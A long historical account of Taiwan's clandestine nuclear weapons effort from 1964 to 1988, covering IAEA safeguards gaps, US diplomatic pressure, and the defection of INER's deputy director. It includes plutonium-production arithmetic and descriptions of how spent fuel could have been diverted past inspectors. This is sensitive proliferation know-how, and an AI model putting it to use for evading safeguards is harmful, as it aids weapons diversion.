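Suppose Taiwan had bought a small reprocessing laboratory from a French company and practised there with uranium from a third country. If the laboratory contained no listed American equipment and no listed material ever entered it, INFCIRC/158 would not have required Taiwan to disclose it or given the IAEA the right to inspect it. Using the laboratory for military research would not have broken the Section 2 pledge.

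The inspectors' rules provide for access to "all places and data and to any person", but only to the extent that the Statute provides, and the Statute ties this access to accounting for safeguarded items. Inspectors could therefore argue for looking elsewhere if listed plutonium went missing, but not for looking into a laboratory because its purpose seemed suspicious.

If Taiwan brought listed fuel into the laboratory, the laboratory would go into Category II, and Taiwan would need the IAEA's acceptance beforehand. But if the laboratory was covered only because of that fuel, the IAEA and Taiwan could agree to limit safeguards to the storage area until some of the fuel moved into the rest of the laboratory. Safeguards on the laboratory would stop once the fuel had left. A government could therefore build a complete laboratory and train its staff before any inspector had a right to enter. The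 parties extended the agreement to non-American supplies only later.

### How the agreement can end

The trilateral agreement lasts as long as the cooperation agreement between the United States and Taiwan. It defines that cooperation agreement to include any "new superseding agreement", so it has stayed in force through two replacements. The two governments replaced the 1955 agreement in 1972, and AIT and TECRO signed a successor that entered into force on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Agreement for Cooperation Between TECRO-AIT Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*. The text that the White House sent to Congress names the new agreement as a successor under this definition and gives it no end date, so the trilateral agreement no longer has one either.

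Any of the three parties can still leave on six months' notice. Safeguards would then continue only on the special fissionable material produced under the agreement, until the IAEA ended them in the normal way. In the fuel example, safeguards would still cover the plutonium in the used rods, but not the unused American fuel or the reactor. Plutonium that Taiwan later made in that reactor with fresh fuel from another supplier would therefore appear to be outside IAEA safeguards.

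The United States would regain the right to inspect anything removed from the list, as long as the cooperation agreement was in force. Taiwan would therefore have to deal with the United States as well as the IAEA before it was free of inspections. Under the current cooperation agreement, the United States could also respond by ending supplies and demanding the return of what it had sent.

Later agreements of this type are harder to leave. In 1973, two years after the signing, the Board agreed that they should last for as long as the state was using the supplied items, and that safeguards should continue on supplied nuclear material and on what the state produced with it. The TRR agreement was already closer to that standard, since it has no notice clause and stays in force until the IAEA has ended safeguards on the reactor and on all the material in the main part of its inventory. Formally,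 then, Taiwan could end the trilateral agreement by giving notice, but not the TRR agreement.

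## What did inspectors and the United States find and stop in 1976–78?

IAEA inspectors and American officials found that Taiwan was secretly trying to buy reprocessing technology, that the TRR's fuel pond had an exit the IAEA was not watching, and that a military institute was probably researching uranium enrichment. They did not find a bomb or any missing plutonium. In September 1976 Taiwan promised the United States to give up reprocessing. In the spring of 1977, under more pressure, it closed a small plutonium laboratory and shut down the TRR, which restarted in 1978. The closures came the year after the promise, so accounts in which Taiwan dismantled its weapons programme in 1976 are mistaken.

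### The Hsinchu plan

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Taiwan launched its own programme, the "Hsinchu Project", shortly afterwards (Taipei Times, 1999). Accounts differ on who was behind it. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was the main force behind the project. A vice-minister of defence considered the project impractical, but Chiang insisted on it. In *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr (1999) writes that Hsu may well have been right about Chiang.

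The plan came from the military's Chungshan institute. It had three parts: a heavy-water reactor to make plutonium, a plant to make the heavy water, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium. The German company Siemens estimated that it could design and build all three for $120 million.

Chiang sent the plan to Wu Ta-you, a physicist who had just arrived from the United States to advise him on science. Wu wrote a report in July 1967 and later published it in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (Wu 1988). He expected the plan to cost more than $140–150 million, when Taiwan's foreign-exchange reserves were a few tens of millions. He also thought Taiwan had too few scientists and that a plutonium plant under the Ministry of Defence would look like a weapons project, especially because the same institute wanted to build rockets. He advised buying only a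 reactor at first, on IAEA terms and under a civilian committee, and finding ways to build the other two plants later.

In a passage added in 1988, Wu also argued that nuclear weapons would make an attack on Taiwan more likely, and that the island was too small to absorb a nuclear strike and hit back. In the 1967 text, he wrote about money, staff and appearances, and recommended delay.

According to Wu, Chiang accepted all his suggestions that August. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits Wu with helping to stop one of Taiwan's most direct attempts to develop nuclear weapons, for which some in the military called him a traitor. Wu himself regretted that his advice had no effect on what followed, and the budget supports his view. On 31 December 1967, Chiang told Wu that about $30 million a year would go to science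 and technology, half of it for nuclear energy. That $15 million a year was more than the $12 million a year the Ministry of Defence had requested for the Hsinchu plan.

The Siemens deal fell through, but safeguards would not have prevented it. The US Embassy in Taipei (1967) reported that Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, discussed the purchase with an American diplomat in February 1967 and denied any link to weapons research. The embassy did not believe him and wanted Washington to block the sale. The State Department replied that it could not do so in good faith if West Germany insisted on IAEA safeguards.

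Taiwan then bought the parts separately. In 1969 the cabinet ordered the 40-megawatt TRR from Canada. The reactor could not generate electricity, and it was the same model as the one behind India's first nuclear test in 1974 (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Taiwan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from the United States in 1969, but the Nixon administration vetoed the sale. Taiwan used equipment from American, French, German and other suppliers to build a small reprocessing facility, a plutonium chemistry laboratory and a plant that could make twice as much uranium fuel as the TRR needed. The reprocessing facility was called the "hot laboratory", a general term for a laboratory with shielding for highly radioactive material.

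The TRR started up in April 1973. The American embassy had reported two months earlier that the Taiwanese treated it as a military secret under an admiral's direct control. It was supposedly a research reactor, but people had begun to say that it had no research programme.

### How much plutonium could the TRR make?

As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about 0.9 g of plutonium for every megawatt of heat that it produces for a day. If the TRR ran at full power for 80 per cent of the year, it would make:

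40 MW × 365 days × 0.8 × 0.9 g = 10,512 g, or about 10.5 kg a year

This is about 1.3 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The reactor could have made 8 kg by running for 61 per cent of the year.

In November 1972 the CIA estimated that the TRR could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. At 10.5 kg a year, that would be just over 5 kg per weapon, between the IAEA's figure of 8 kg and the US Department of Energy's 4 kg. In April 1973 State Department scientists gave a more cautious estimate, that a year at full capacity could yield enough for one test weapon. The two estimates are compatible, since a first bomb might well use more plutonium than later ones.

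The scientists added that Taiwan would need somewhere to reprocess the fuel. Staff could learn reprocessing at the hot laboratory, but it was too small to produce enough plutonium for weapons. Cheng told American officials that it would produce about 300 g of plutonium a year. At that rate, separating 8 kg would take almost 27 years. The American embassy had heard that it would produce only a few grams. American diplomats spent much of the next few years trying to stop Taiwan from getting a bigger plant.

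### What did American analysts think Taipei wanted?

The State Department asked for the CIA's estimate of Taiwan's nuclear plans a few months after President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. A Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked his new relationship with China. The analysts believed that Taipei intended "to develop the capacity to fabricate and test a nuclear device" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2007), but that it was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They also doubted that Taipei would decide to test or stockpile weapons, because that might provoke Beijing and alienate the United States, on which Taiwan depended for its security.

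In *GRC's Atomic Weapons Program*, a paper from the American embassy in Taipei, Thomas likewise wrote that Taiwan wanted to be able to make a weapon but had no active intent to build one. In April 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that Taiwan then had no plans for systematic weapons development. The US intelligence community's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* (1974) gave a more alarming assessment, describing Taipei as running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and putting a device about five years away.

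These assessments differ more on where Taiwan's activities would lead than on what those activities were. From outside, an ambitious civilian programme would have looked much the same as an effort to build up a capability and decide later whether to use it. State Department scientists acknowledged this difficulty in 1973, writing that a lack of hard evidence did not prove a lack of intention.

### The reprocessing deals of 1972–73

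The first warning about a large reprocessing plant came on 22 November 1972, when E. Abel, the scientific counsellor at the West German embassy in Washington, told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a plant with a German firm. Cheng called it small, but other information suggested that it could reprocess 50 tons of fuel a year.

The Americans gave Cheng two reasons for dropping the reprocessing plant. It would be uneconomic, and the IAEA would find it hard to safeguard. Reprocessing requires constant inspection, and the agency was already under pressure to end its contacts with Taiwan. If it had to station inspectors there, it might be forced to leave altogether. This worry was plausible, and raising it also let the Americans politely avoid accusing an ally of wanting a bomb.

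In January 1973 the American ambassadors in Taipei and Bonn protested formally. West Germany's Foreign Office pressured the company, Uhde, which withdrew, leaving Taiwan with no plant to buy. The next day Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said his government had decided not to buy the plant.

In August Cheng and a colleague again described plans for reprocessing to the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose representative strongly discouraged them. On 12 October American officials learned that Taiwan had also approached Belgian and French companies.

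In November 1973 the United States sent a study team to Taiwan's nuclear installations. The team told Shen it had picked up hints that some people in the government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned that Taiwan would put American nuclear cooperation at risk unless it removed any ambiguity. Shen replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of acquiring a reprocessing plant. William Gleysteen, the deputy head of the American embassy, who took part in the visit, would not guarantee that the matter was settled. He advised Washington to raise any new suspicions directly with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son. Some documents on the visit were still classified when Burr published the others in 2007.

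### The pledge of September 1976

Suspicions arose again in the summer of 1976, when American embassies reported that Taiwan was negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Meanwhile, Rudolph Rometsch, the IAEA's safeguards chief, inspected the TRR and related facilities, and his findings raised concern about secret reprocessing at INER. According to Burr, IAEA visits had led to suspicions that INER had diverted fuel rods.

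Rometsch also spoke to a Washington Post reporter. When the American mission to the IAEA questioned him about the interview, he said he had told the reporter only that Taiwan could eventually reprocess fuel at a pilot plant, not that it was already doing so. Ten days later the paper ran the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel". Shen dismissed such stories as "wild reports", though he worded his denial about reprocessing carefully.

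By September the State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Secretary of State Henry Kissinger approved a formal protest, which Ambassador Leonard Unger delivered. The United States insisted that no reprocessing take place in Taiwan. On 12 September the Taiwanese government replied in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Unger then met Chiang, who tried to blur the issue but then agreed to stop work on a pilot plant. A few days later the cabinet publicly renounced both nuclear weapons and reprocessing technology.

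The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, because it meant to keep watching. When Unger explained this to Chiang in October, the premier offered to let American scientists work anywhere in Taiwan's nuclear field at Taiwan's expense. Unger had doubts, partly because having Americans in residence might suggest that the United States was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. But the offer gave him an opening to propose periodic visits by expert teams.

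Under the September agreement, Taiwan kept the TRR running and the hot laboratory open. Its written promise covered reprocessing but did not mention enriching uranium or making heavy water, and both soon caused new disputes. The agreement therefore fell well short of shutting down the nuclear programme "for good", which The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) describes as its aim.

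The government also seems to have broken the promise, or failed to make INER keep it. By early January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. Unger protested again, this time to an apparently "bewildered" vice foreign minister, who said he would look into it.

### The team of January 1977 and the exit port

Later that month Burton Levin of the State Department took a team of American experts to Taiwan. They inspected facilities and explained that Washington was becoming stricter about some kinds of nuclear research. INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes" after the presentation, according to the embassy's cable.

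The team's report apparently covered heavy-water production and the hot laboratory. Unger thought it confirmed suspicions that INER was carrying out an apparent government decision to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive. He recommended a "very strong stand" against the whole research programme. When Burr wrote about the visit thirty years later, much about it was still unclear, including the report's full contents.

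The most worrying discovery was an unsafeguarded exit port at the pond where the TRR's used fuel cooled. Joerg Menzel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who had been on the January team, learned of it in early March from someone he met in Tokyo who had found the port on a recent visit to the reactor. The State Department has blacked out the person's identity, but Burr thinks it was most likely an IAEA inspector.

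The plutonium was in the used fuel stored in the pond. INER's staff could have moved this fuel to the hot laboratory through an unwatched port and put dummy elements in its place between inspections. According to the cable about the meeting, the agency's inspectors blamed a lack of Taiwanese cooperation more than the safeguards. That may be fair, but safeguards are supposed to work even when the operator doesn't cooperate.

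Nobody had found a diversion at the time of the cable, and the exit port was not evidence that anyone had used it. The Diplomat goes further and states that in 1977 inspectors detected attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor facility, in violation of safeguards. Burr mentions "deceptive practices" at the TRR that suggested possible diversion, so there were grounds for suspicion beyond the port, but not proof.

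The IAEA responded by adding cameras at the TRR, examining the used fuel and checking Taiwan's declarations more closely, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Taiwan had volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency also took steps to inspect all nuclear sites in Taiwan.

### The demands of 26 March 1977

The new Carter administration no longer thought that a promise about reprocessing was enough. On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a script for a meeting with Chiang. He was to say that much of INER's work had far more to do with nuclear explosives than with nuclear power, and to make these demands:

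| American demand | What had happened by the end of 1977 |
|---|---|
| Place all present and future nuclear facilities and material under the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement | Taiwan had agreed in an exchange of notes; Washington was pressing for quick implementation |
| End fuel-cycle work, including any enrichment or heavy-water production, and reorient facilities that could lead to weapons-usable material | Taiwan had closed the hot laboratory and discussed dismantling it with an American team |
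| Suspend the TRR | Taiwan had shut it down and was asking to restart it |
| Transfer all plutonium to the United States | The two sides had discussed disposal; the agreed terms were secret |
| Avoid any work that, after consultation with the United States, proved to have a use in nuclear explosives | The United States had reviewed INER's research programme project by project |

The last demand was the broadest because it went beyond checking whether listed material was missing, which the IAEA could do, and sought a US say in what Taiwanese scientists were allowed to study.

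Chiang gave way in April. On 29 April Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reported to the president that the effort to "crack down" on the heavy-water project and the hot laboratory had worked. A week later Unger wrote that Taiwan's leaders had made an "honest, albeit reluctant" effort to comply. They had closed the laboratory, shut down the reactor and cancelled a reprocessing deal with a foreign company.

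Only a few people at INER knew why the reactor had stopped. The others heard that it was down for routine maintenance. Cheng worried that they would become suspicious if this went on too long, so he asked Washington for a quick restart. The Americans told him to be patient. Unger still wanted to treat him well, because he considered Cheng one of the "moderates" and had heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear leadership.

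An American technical team arrived at the end of May and found officials eager to show complete compliance. The embassy still warned against complacency, because Taiwan's fears for its security would continue to give some people an argument for nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, the State Department asked Cheng new questions about plutonium processing and separating uranium-233, an artificial form of uranium that can also fuel a bomb.

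In 2007 the 1977 notes were still classified and no record of Unger's meeting with Chiang was available, so the demands are better documented than Taiwan's promises in reply.

### The terms for restarting the TRR

On 22 December 1977 Washington sent Unger its conditions for allowing the reactor to restart. The conditions are in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), which a US appeals panel declassified in December 2015.

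Taiwan would have to ship all the TRR's used fuel to a site chosen by the United States and pay for the transport. Until it could do so, the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch INER move it to dry storage and seal each storage location. The pond could never hold more than about 50 used elements, a quarter of the reactor's core. If a full core had run for a year and made 10.5 kg of plutonium, 50 elements would contain about 2.6 kg. That is well under a significant quantity, so an unwatched exit would matter much less.

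The United States did not object to most of INER's research programme, but it reserved two subjects for further discussion. INER could not chemically analyse used fuel until the two governments had agreed on how to distinguish analysis from reprocessing. It could study heavy-water reactor designs only on paper. The Americans also recorded their understanding that INER had stopped separating americium from plutonium.

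They also wanted the TRR changed. It ran on natural uranium, which is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. If fuel enriched to about 20 per cent proved practicable, INER would have to convert the reactor to use it. This fuel produces less plutonium because it contains less uranium-238 for the same amount of energy. Meanwhile, the reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years, or longer if conversion was delayed for reasons outside Taiwan's control.

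Finally, the United States would keep "unlimited access to all ROC nuclear facilities on a continuing basis", a right it already had under the 1977 notes. Although the United States was not a party to the TRR's safeguards agreement, it was now telling Taiwan what inspections to arrange with the IAEA before restarting the reactor, and could send its own experts to look.

The Diplomat reported that the government had declassified this document in full, but the main paragraphs on safeguards at the TRR are still blacked out. Readers can learn how the IAEA would seal the used fuel, but not what else the United States wanted inspectors to do there.

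Taiwan received the proposal well, according to Unger. The terms had required Taiwan to pay for transport. But according to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*, Canada, which had originally supplied the fuel, agreed in April 1978 to pay for transporting 470 used elements, more than two full cores. The reactor resumed operation sometime that year. Converting it took longer than the Americans had hoped, and they didn't complete a package of proposals to present to Taiwan for starting the conversion "as soon as possible" until the summer of 1980.

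### Suspected enrichment in 1978

In the summer of 1978 another American team visited the military's Chungshan institute. Its director, General Tang, did not want the team there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons work. The team learned of a scientist working on laser enrichment, which separates uranium isotopes using light tuned to affect only one of them. If it worked, it could provide bomb material without a reactor or a reprocessing plant, unlike the plutonium route through the TRR.

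The cables are heavily censored, and Burr concludes only that the institute "may have been" running a secret enrichment programme. The team could not rule out similar work elsewhere. The National Security Archive's *Interagency Panel Grants Archive Appeal, Also Releases 9/11 and Taiwan Documents* dates the resulting quarrel to 1977, but the cable is from September 1978.

American agencies reviewed the team's "tentative findings" and decided to protest to Chiang, who was now president, according to the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978). They warned that if suspicions continued, Washington could not keep supporting export licences for Taiwan's nuclear power programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter had signed earlier that year, also allowed the government to suspend nuclear exports to a country that had violated safeguards or a cooperation agreement.

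Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang told him that the United States "should take the President's word", and complained that Washington was exploiting Taiwan's vulnerability to treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss the details and said Unger should take nuclear matters to the Foreign Ministry in future.

Within a week, however, he sent Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a broader promise than the 1976 one. He wrote that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". The word "device" made it harder to call an explosion peaceful, as India had done in 1974. He also denied that the Chungshan institute's work had anything to do with weapons, and again invited American scientists to work in Taiwan.

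Chiang's denial is hard to reconcile with what the American team had learned that summer, unless the laser work had already stopped or he did not count it as enrichment research. American officials nevertheless considered the letter "highly reassuring". They said in talking points for a briefing of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there was no evidence of a weapons development programme or an attempt to produce bomb material, though some INER projects needed "close scrutiny".

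Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. Vance's letter was still secret in 2007, and the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* lists six documents from 1978 on US–Taiwan nuclear relations whose titles are classified and whose contents stayed secret after an appeal in the year to September 2014.

Some Taiwanese officials still wanted the option of building nuclear weapons. In January 1979, days after the United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing, the embassy reported that a senior official had argued for developing them at a defence symposium. "We need not keep the promise strictly and suffer," he said, though others there opposed him. Another American team that visited in May found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no suspicious research, but Taiwan returned to reprocessing in the 1980s.

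## How was the weapons work revived, and how did it end in 1988?

During the 1980s Taiwan tried to get within a few months of having a nuclear weapon without building one. INER began building a new plant for separating plutonium, breaking promises Taiwan had made to the United States in 1976 and 1978. INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was passing information to the CIA, which took him out of Taiwan in January 1988. American officials then visited INER, found the plant, and demanded that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the TRR. By late March Taiwan had stopped construction and closed the reactor.

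### Ten years of delay at the TRR

Under the American terms of December 1977, INER was to convert the TRR to enriched fuel and ship its used fuel abroad, but neither happened quickly. In October 1980, INER's experts disparaged the American conversion plan and proposed a partial conversion of their own, according to the State Department chronology. The United States did not get Taiwan's agreement in writing until June 1982. When an American team went back that September to check on the conversion, it did not bring up the used fuel.

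In the State Department memorandum *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, Negroponte (1986) told a colleague that the reactor's operation had "continued unabated". It discharged 180 used rods a year, and about 2,000 were in storage. Moving them all to the United States would cost around $100 million, but the 1982 agreement settled only the costs for rods that had come from Canada, about $20 million of the total. Negroponte thought bargaining over the remaining costs could be difficult.

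The delay mattered because Taiwan already had enough plutonium for a small arsenal. The plutonium was still in used fuel, but the stock was growing. If a core of about 200 rods made 10.5 kg of plutonium in a year, each rod held about 52 g. At that rate, the 2,000 rods contained about 105 kg, or 13 times the IAEA's significant quantity. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure depends on how hard INER ran the reactor.

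In early January 1988, the two governments were still working on converting the TRR and moving the fuel. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), an index of documents that an American appeals panel released that September, lists one on "Assistance to TRR Conversion" from 22 December 1987 and a draft agreement on the second phase of moving the fuel dated 7 January 1988, the week Chang left Taiwan.

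### Weapons on demand

*Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Andrea Stricker and David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, draws on in-depth interviews with Chang. According to its description on Barnes & Noble's website, the book argues that Taiwan wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons "on demand", within three to six months. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) likewise concludes that Taipei wanted the materials, know-how and facilities to build a device within a few months, but had no specific intention of building one. That would presumably have been too little time for either Beijing or Washington to stop it.

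American analysts had suspected something close to this in the early 1970s. A capability that stopped short of a bomb carried less risk of a Chinese attack or a break with the United States, as long as nobody found out. Taiwan could wait until a crisis to decide whether to build one, when American protection might have become doubtful anyway.

INER still needed a place to separate the plutonium. It had closed its first hot laboratory in 1977, and in the 1980s it started work on new hot cells, shielded rooms where operators work by remote control. Hot cells have ordinary uses in nuclear research, but INER hid one from the Americans and had little innocent reason to do so. The Institute for Science and International Security says the government also wanted to turn plutonium into metal, which has few civilian uses.

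Taiwan would also have needed to turn any separated plutonium into a weapon. Accounts of the programme describe technicians practising skills such as shaping radioactive metal into parts, so that they could start production if ordered. According to Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, Chang described a plan to make nuclear weapons small enough to fit inside the auxiliary fuel tanks of Taiwan's new Indigenous Defense Fighter. The military was developing the fighter and medium-range ballistic missiles at the same time as the nuclear project, in response to China's growing strength.

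A first bomb would be hard to fit in a fuel tank, because early designs tend to be big and heavy. The plan therefore suggests that the designers were doing serious work, or at least had been set a difficult target. How far they got is much less certain. Most of the public detail about the weapon comes from Chang, who was well placed to know but also has a reputation to defend.

It is also unclear how well "revived" describes the work. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a second attempt at plutonium separation in the late 1980s, after American pressure ended the first. Albright and Stricker's later book covers plutonium work and weapons research through the 1970s and 1980s. Both accounts could be right if reprocessing stopped in 1977 but the less visible research on weapon design continued.

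### Chang Hsien-yi

Chang was born in 1943, trained at a military engineering college and received a doctorate in nuclear physics from the University of Tennessee in 1976. Some news reports give his last job in Taiwan as deputy director of INER and others as deputy director of the "First Institute" of the military's Chungshan institute, but both titles refer to the same post. Although INER looked like a civilian laboratory, its deputy director was an army colonel, and the Chungshan institute had drawn up the Hsinchu plan.

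Accounts disagree about when he began working for the CIA. Some say an officer recruited him in the 1970s, while he was a student in America. Lo and Chung, drawing on the oral history he published in Chinese in 2016, date the contact to 1982. The agency gave him a polygraph test, and he met his handler near the Shilin market in Taipei. If the later date is right, the CIA gained him as a source just as Taiwan was finally putting its promises about the TRR in writing.

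His explanations of his motives date from many years later. At the launch of the oral history, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", the Taipei Times reported in January 2017. In a 2025 interview, he also told CNN how the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had affected him (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*).

According to The Diplomat, the CIA brought him out because American officials thought his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as the source, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. Washington therefore needed him out of Taiwan before it could confront Taipei with what he knew. His family flew to Japan on 8 January 1988, apparently on holiday, and he left for the United States the next day.

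On 14 March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), a column of short news items, reported that Taiwan's defence minister had disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest. Newspapers in Taipei suggested he might have fled with confidential blueprints showing that Taiwan planned to make nuclear weapons. Later accounts disagree about whether he took many secret papers or none. The disagreement matters less because the Americans could go and look at the building.

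### The demands on Lee Teng-hui

President Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, a few days after Chang left. Some people in Taiwan have suggested that the defection killed him, but Chang does not believe this. Chiang had personally given the assurances of 1976 and 1978, and in September 1978 the State Department had warned that another incident would have "drastic" consequences. Washington had to raise the matter with Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui. The Reagan administration thought the project might have continued without Lee's knowledge while he was vice president.

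According to Burr, American officials visited INER soon afterwards and found a hot-cell facility. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the TRR, and that Lee sign a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Taiwan had made similar promises before. When Burr wrote in 2007, he was still waiting for the government to declassify documents about the episode.

The appeals panel's 2014 release filled in some of the sequence. The document dates in the table below come from its index, so they show when officials were dealing with a subject. The work itself may have happened somewhat earlier or later.

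| 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Draft agreement on the second phase of removing the TRR's used fuel |
| 8–9 January | Chang and his family leave Taiwan |
| 13 January | Chiang Ching-kuo dies and Lee Teng-hui succeeds him |
| 21 March | American document on IAEA safeguards and the decommissioning of the TRR |
| 24 March | American newspapers report the secret plant and name Chang as the informant |
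| 20 May–20 June | Documents on shipping Taiwan's heavy water to the United States |
| 10 June | Document on a joint working group's meeting about the TRR |
| 17 and 28 October | Documents on American visits to the Chungshan institute |

The index misdates a cable about a New York Times article on Chang to 24 March 1987, when Chang was still in his job. The cable must be from 1988. On 24 March 1988 the Los Angeles Times summarised the article, reporting that Taiwan, under American pressure, had stopped building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium from used fuel. It also reported that Taiwan had shut its "largest civilian nuclear reactor". If this means the TRR, it is wrong, because the reactors in Taiwan's power stations were far larger.

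Removing the heavy water made the shutdown much harder to reverse, because the TRR could not run on natural uranium without it and Taiwan had given up making its own in the 1970s. The two sides had spent ten years on a plan to convert the reactor to enriched fuel, and that plan no longer had a purpose.

The used fuel took longer because there was so much of it. According to Taiwanese accounts, Washington demanded the return of 699 rods under the supervision of American and IAEA officials, about a third of the 2,000 that Negroponte counted in 1986. The two figures are consistent if the first phase of shipments had already removed most of the others, or if the demand covered only the next phase. In 2014 Taiwanese newspapers reported INER's admission that six hydrogen explosions had leaked radiation at its site in 1988, and linked the explosions to the aftermath of Chang's defection.

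Washington continued civilian nuclear cooperation with Taiwan. It used the existing joint committee to deal with the TRR, and by late 1988 American concern about the programme had faded, according to The Diplomat. The visits to the Chungshan institute that autumn suggest that American officials still wanted to check for themselves. In its 2019 collection of documents on Taiwan, the National Security Archive says only that Chang's removal forced Taiwan to "Move Research Away from Weapons".

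### What IAEA inspectors had and had not seen

The IAEA had monitored the TRR's fuel more closely since the late 1970s, and Negroponte called the safeguards "adequate" in 1986. That was a fair judgement of the fuel safeguards. Each rod contained 52 g of plutonium, so getting 8 kg would have required removing about 150 rods, and inspectors who count rods and review camera recordings have a good chance of noticing the loss.

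As long as nobody brought used fuel into the new hot cells, they would contain no nuclear material to count, and the records for the TRR would still balance. Burr credits American officials with the discovery and treats the CIA's agents as part of the background. The Institute for Science and International Security says the IAEA played a vital role in uncovering the work of the 1970s, but it credits the United States with stopping the work of the late 1980s. Neither describes an IAEA inspector finding the plant.

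A programme designed to stop short of a weapon is difficult for inspectors to deal with. Taiwan did not need to divert any fuel until its leaders decided to build a bomb, so until then inspectors could correctly report that none was missing. Even if they had noticed the missing fuel rods within weeks of a diversion, other governments would have had only a few months to respond.

The United States also never challenged Taiwan's programme in a multilateral forum, according to The Diplomat, so the IAEA's Board had no American complaint to rule on. IAEA safeguards on the TRR continued after the shutdown, because the 1969 agreement applied whether or not the reactor was running. The 2014 index includes two documents from June and July 1988 headed "IAEA Safeguards - Taiwan".

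### How close was Taiwan to a bomb?

Published answers range from a few months to a couple of years, and some Taiwanese claims go further. Much of the disagreement arises because people are measuring different things.

Albright and Stricker's figure of three to six months is how quickly Taiwan wanted to be able to build a weapon after deciding to do so. It assumes a working separation plant, which Taiwan did not have in January 1988. In December 1997 the New York Times reported a study's estimate that Taiwan was one or two years from being able to complete a bomb when Chang defected. The study was probably the article that Albright had just published with his colleague Corey Gay, in which case Albright contributed to both figures. They are compatible if INER needed about a year to finish the plant and prepare the other parts of a weapon. Cheung writes that experts considered the programme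 near completion, which is a reasonable description of the capability to build a bomb but not of a bomb itself.

General Hau Pei-tsun, then head of Taiwan's armed forces, claimed that Taiwanese scientists had achieved a "controlled nuclear reaction". This proves very little about weapons work, because every working reactor produces one and the TRR had been doing so since 1973. Some Taiwanese accounts say that an American satellite photographed a small nuclear explosion at the Jiupeng test range in 1986. That is very hard to believe, because American officials who inspected INER two years later found that it had not yet separated any plutonium. If there was an explosion, it was much more likely a test of conventional explosives.

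It is less clear whether Taiwan separated plutonium in the 1980s. In October 2004 the Associated Press, citing unnamed diplomats, reported that preliminary IAEA samples pointed to separation experiments that had probably continued until about twenty years earlier. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council called the report misleading, according to the Taipei Times. The council said the experiments had ended in the late 1970s and were meant to help develop nuclear power.

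Even by the council's account, the experiments may well have continued after the government promised in September 1976 to stop everything related to reprocessing, since the council says they ended in "the late 70s". The American side took the question seriously enough to discuss it. The American Institute in Taiwan's *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), a leaked cable about talks held that November, refers to "environmental samplings from the 1980s".

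The diplomats' account does not necessarily contradict Burr's. He was writing about the hot cells that the Americans found in 1988, which had not separated any plutonium. Small experiments elsewhere at INER a few years earlier could have left traces for the IAEA to detect, and would have given the staff useful practice. They would not have produced enough plutonium to bring a bomb much closer.

In January 1988, Taiwan probably had ample plutonium in used fuel, an unfinished plant to extract it, and some weapon design work, but no bomb. If it had decided to build one and no one had interfered, it would probably have needed at least a year.

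### Traitor or peacemaker?

Taiwan's Ministry of Defence denied that Chang had worked for the CIA, and in 1999 Burr still called him an "alleged" agent. Chang has since described the work himself, so people now argue about whether he was right to do it.

A former member of Lee Teng-hui's national security team has called the defection a betrayal. Others regret its result, including a Taipei Times columnist who wrote in 2021 that it was one reason Taiwan had no nuclear deterrent in its latest crisis with China. In the 1958 crisis, he recalled, the United States had nuclear cruise missiles in Taiwan and, in his view, deterred China and the Soviet Union by displaying such weapons. By his argument, Taiwan gave up a weapon of its own after the United States, which had once provided the nuclear threat, had withdrawn its recognition.

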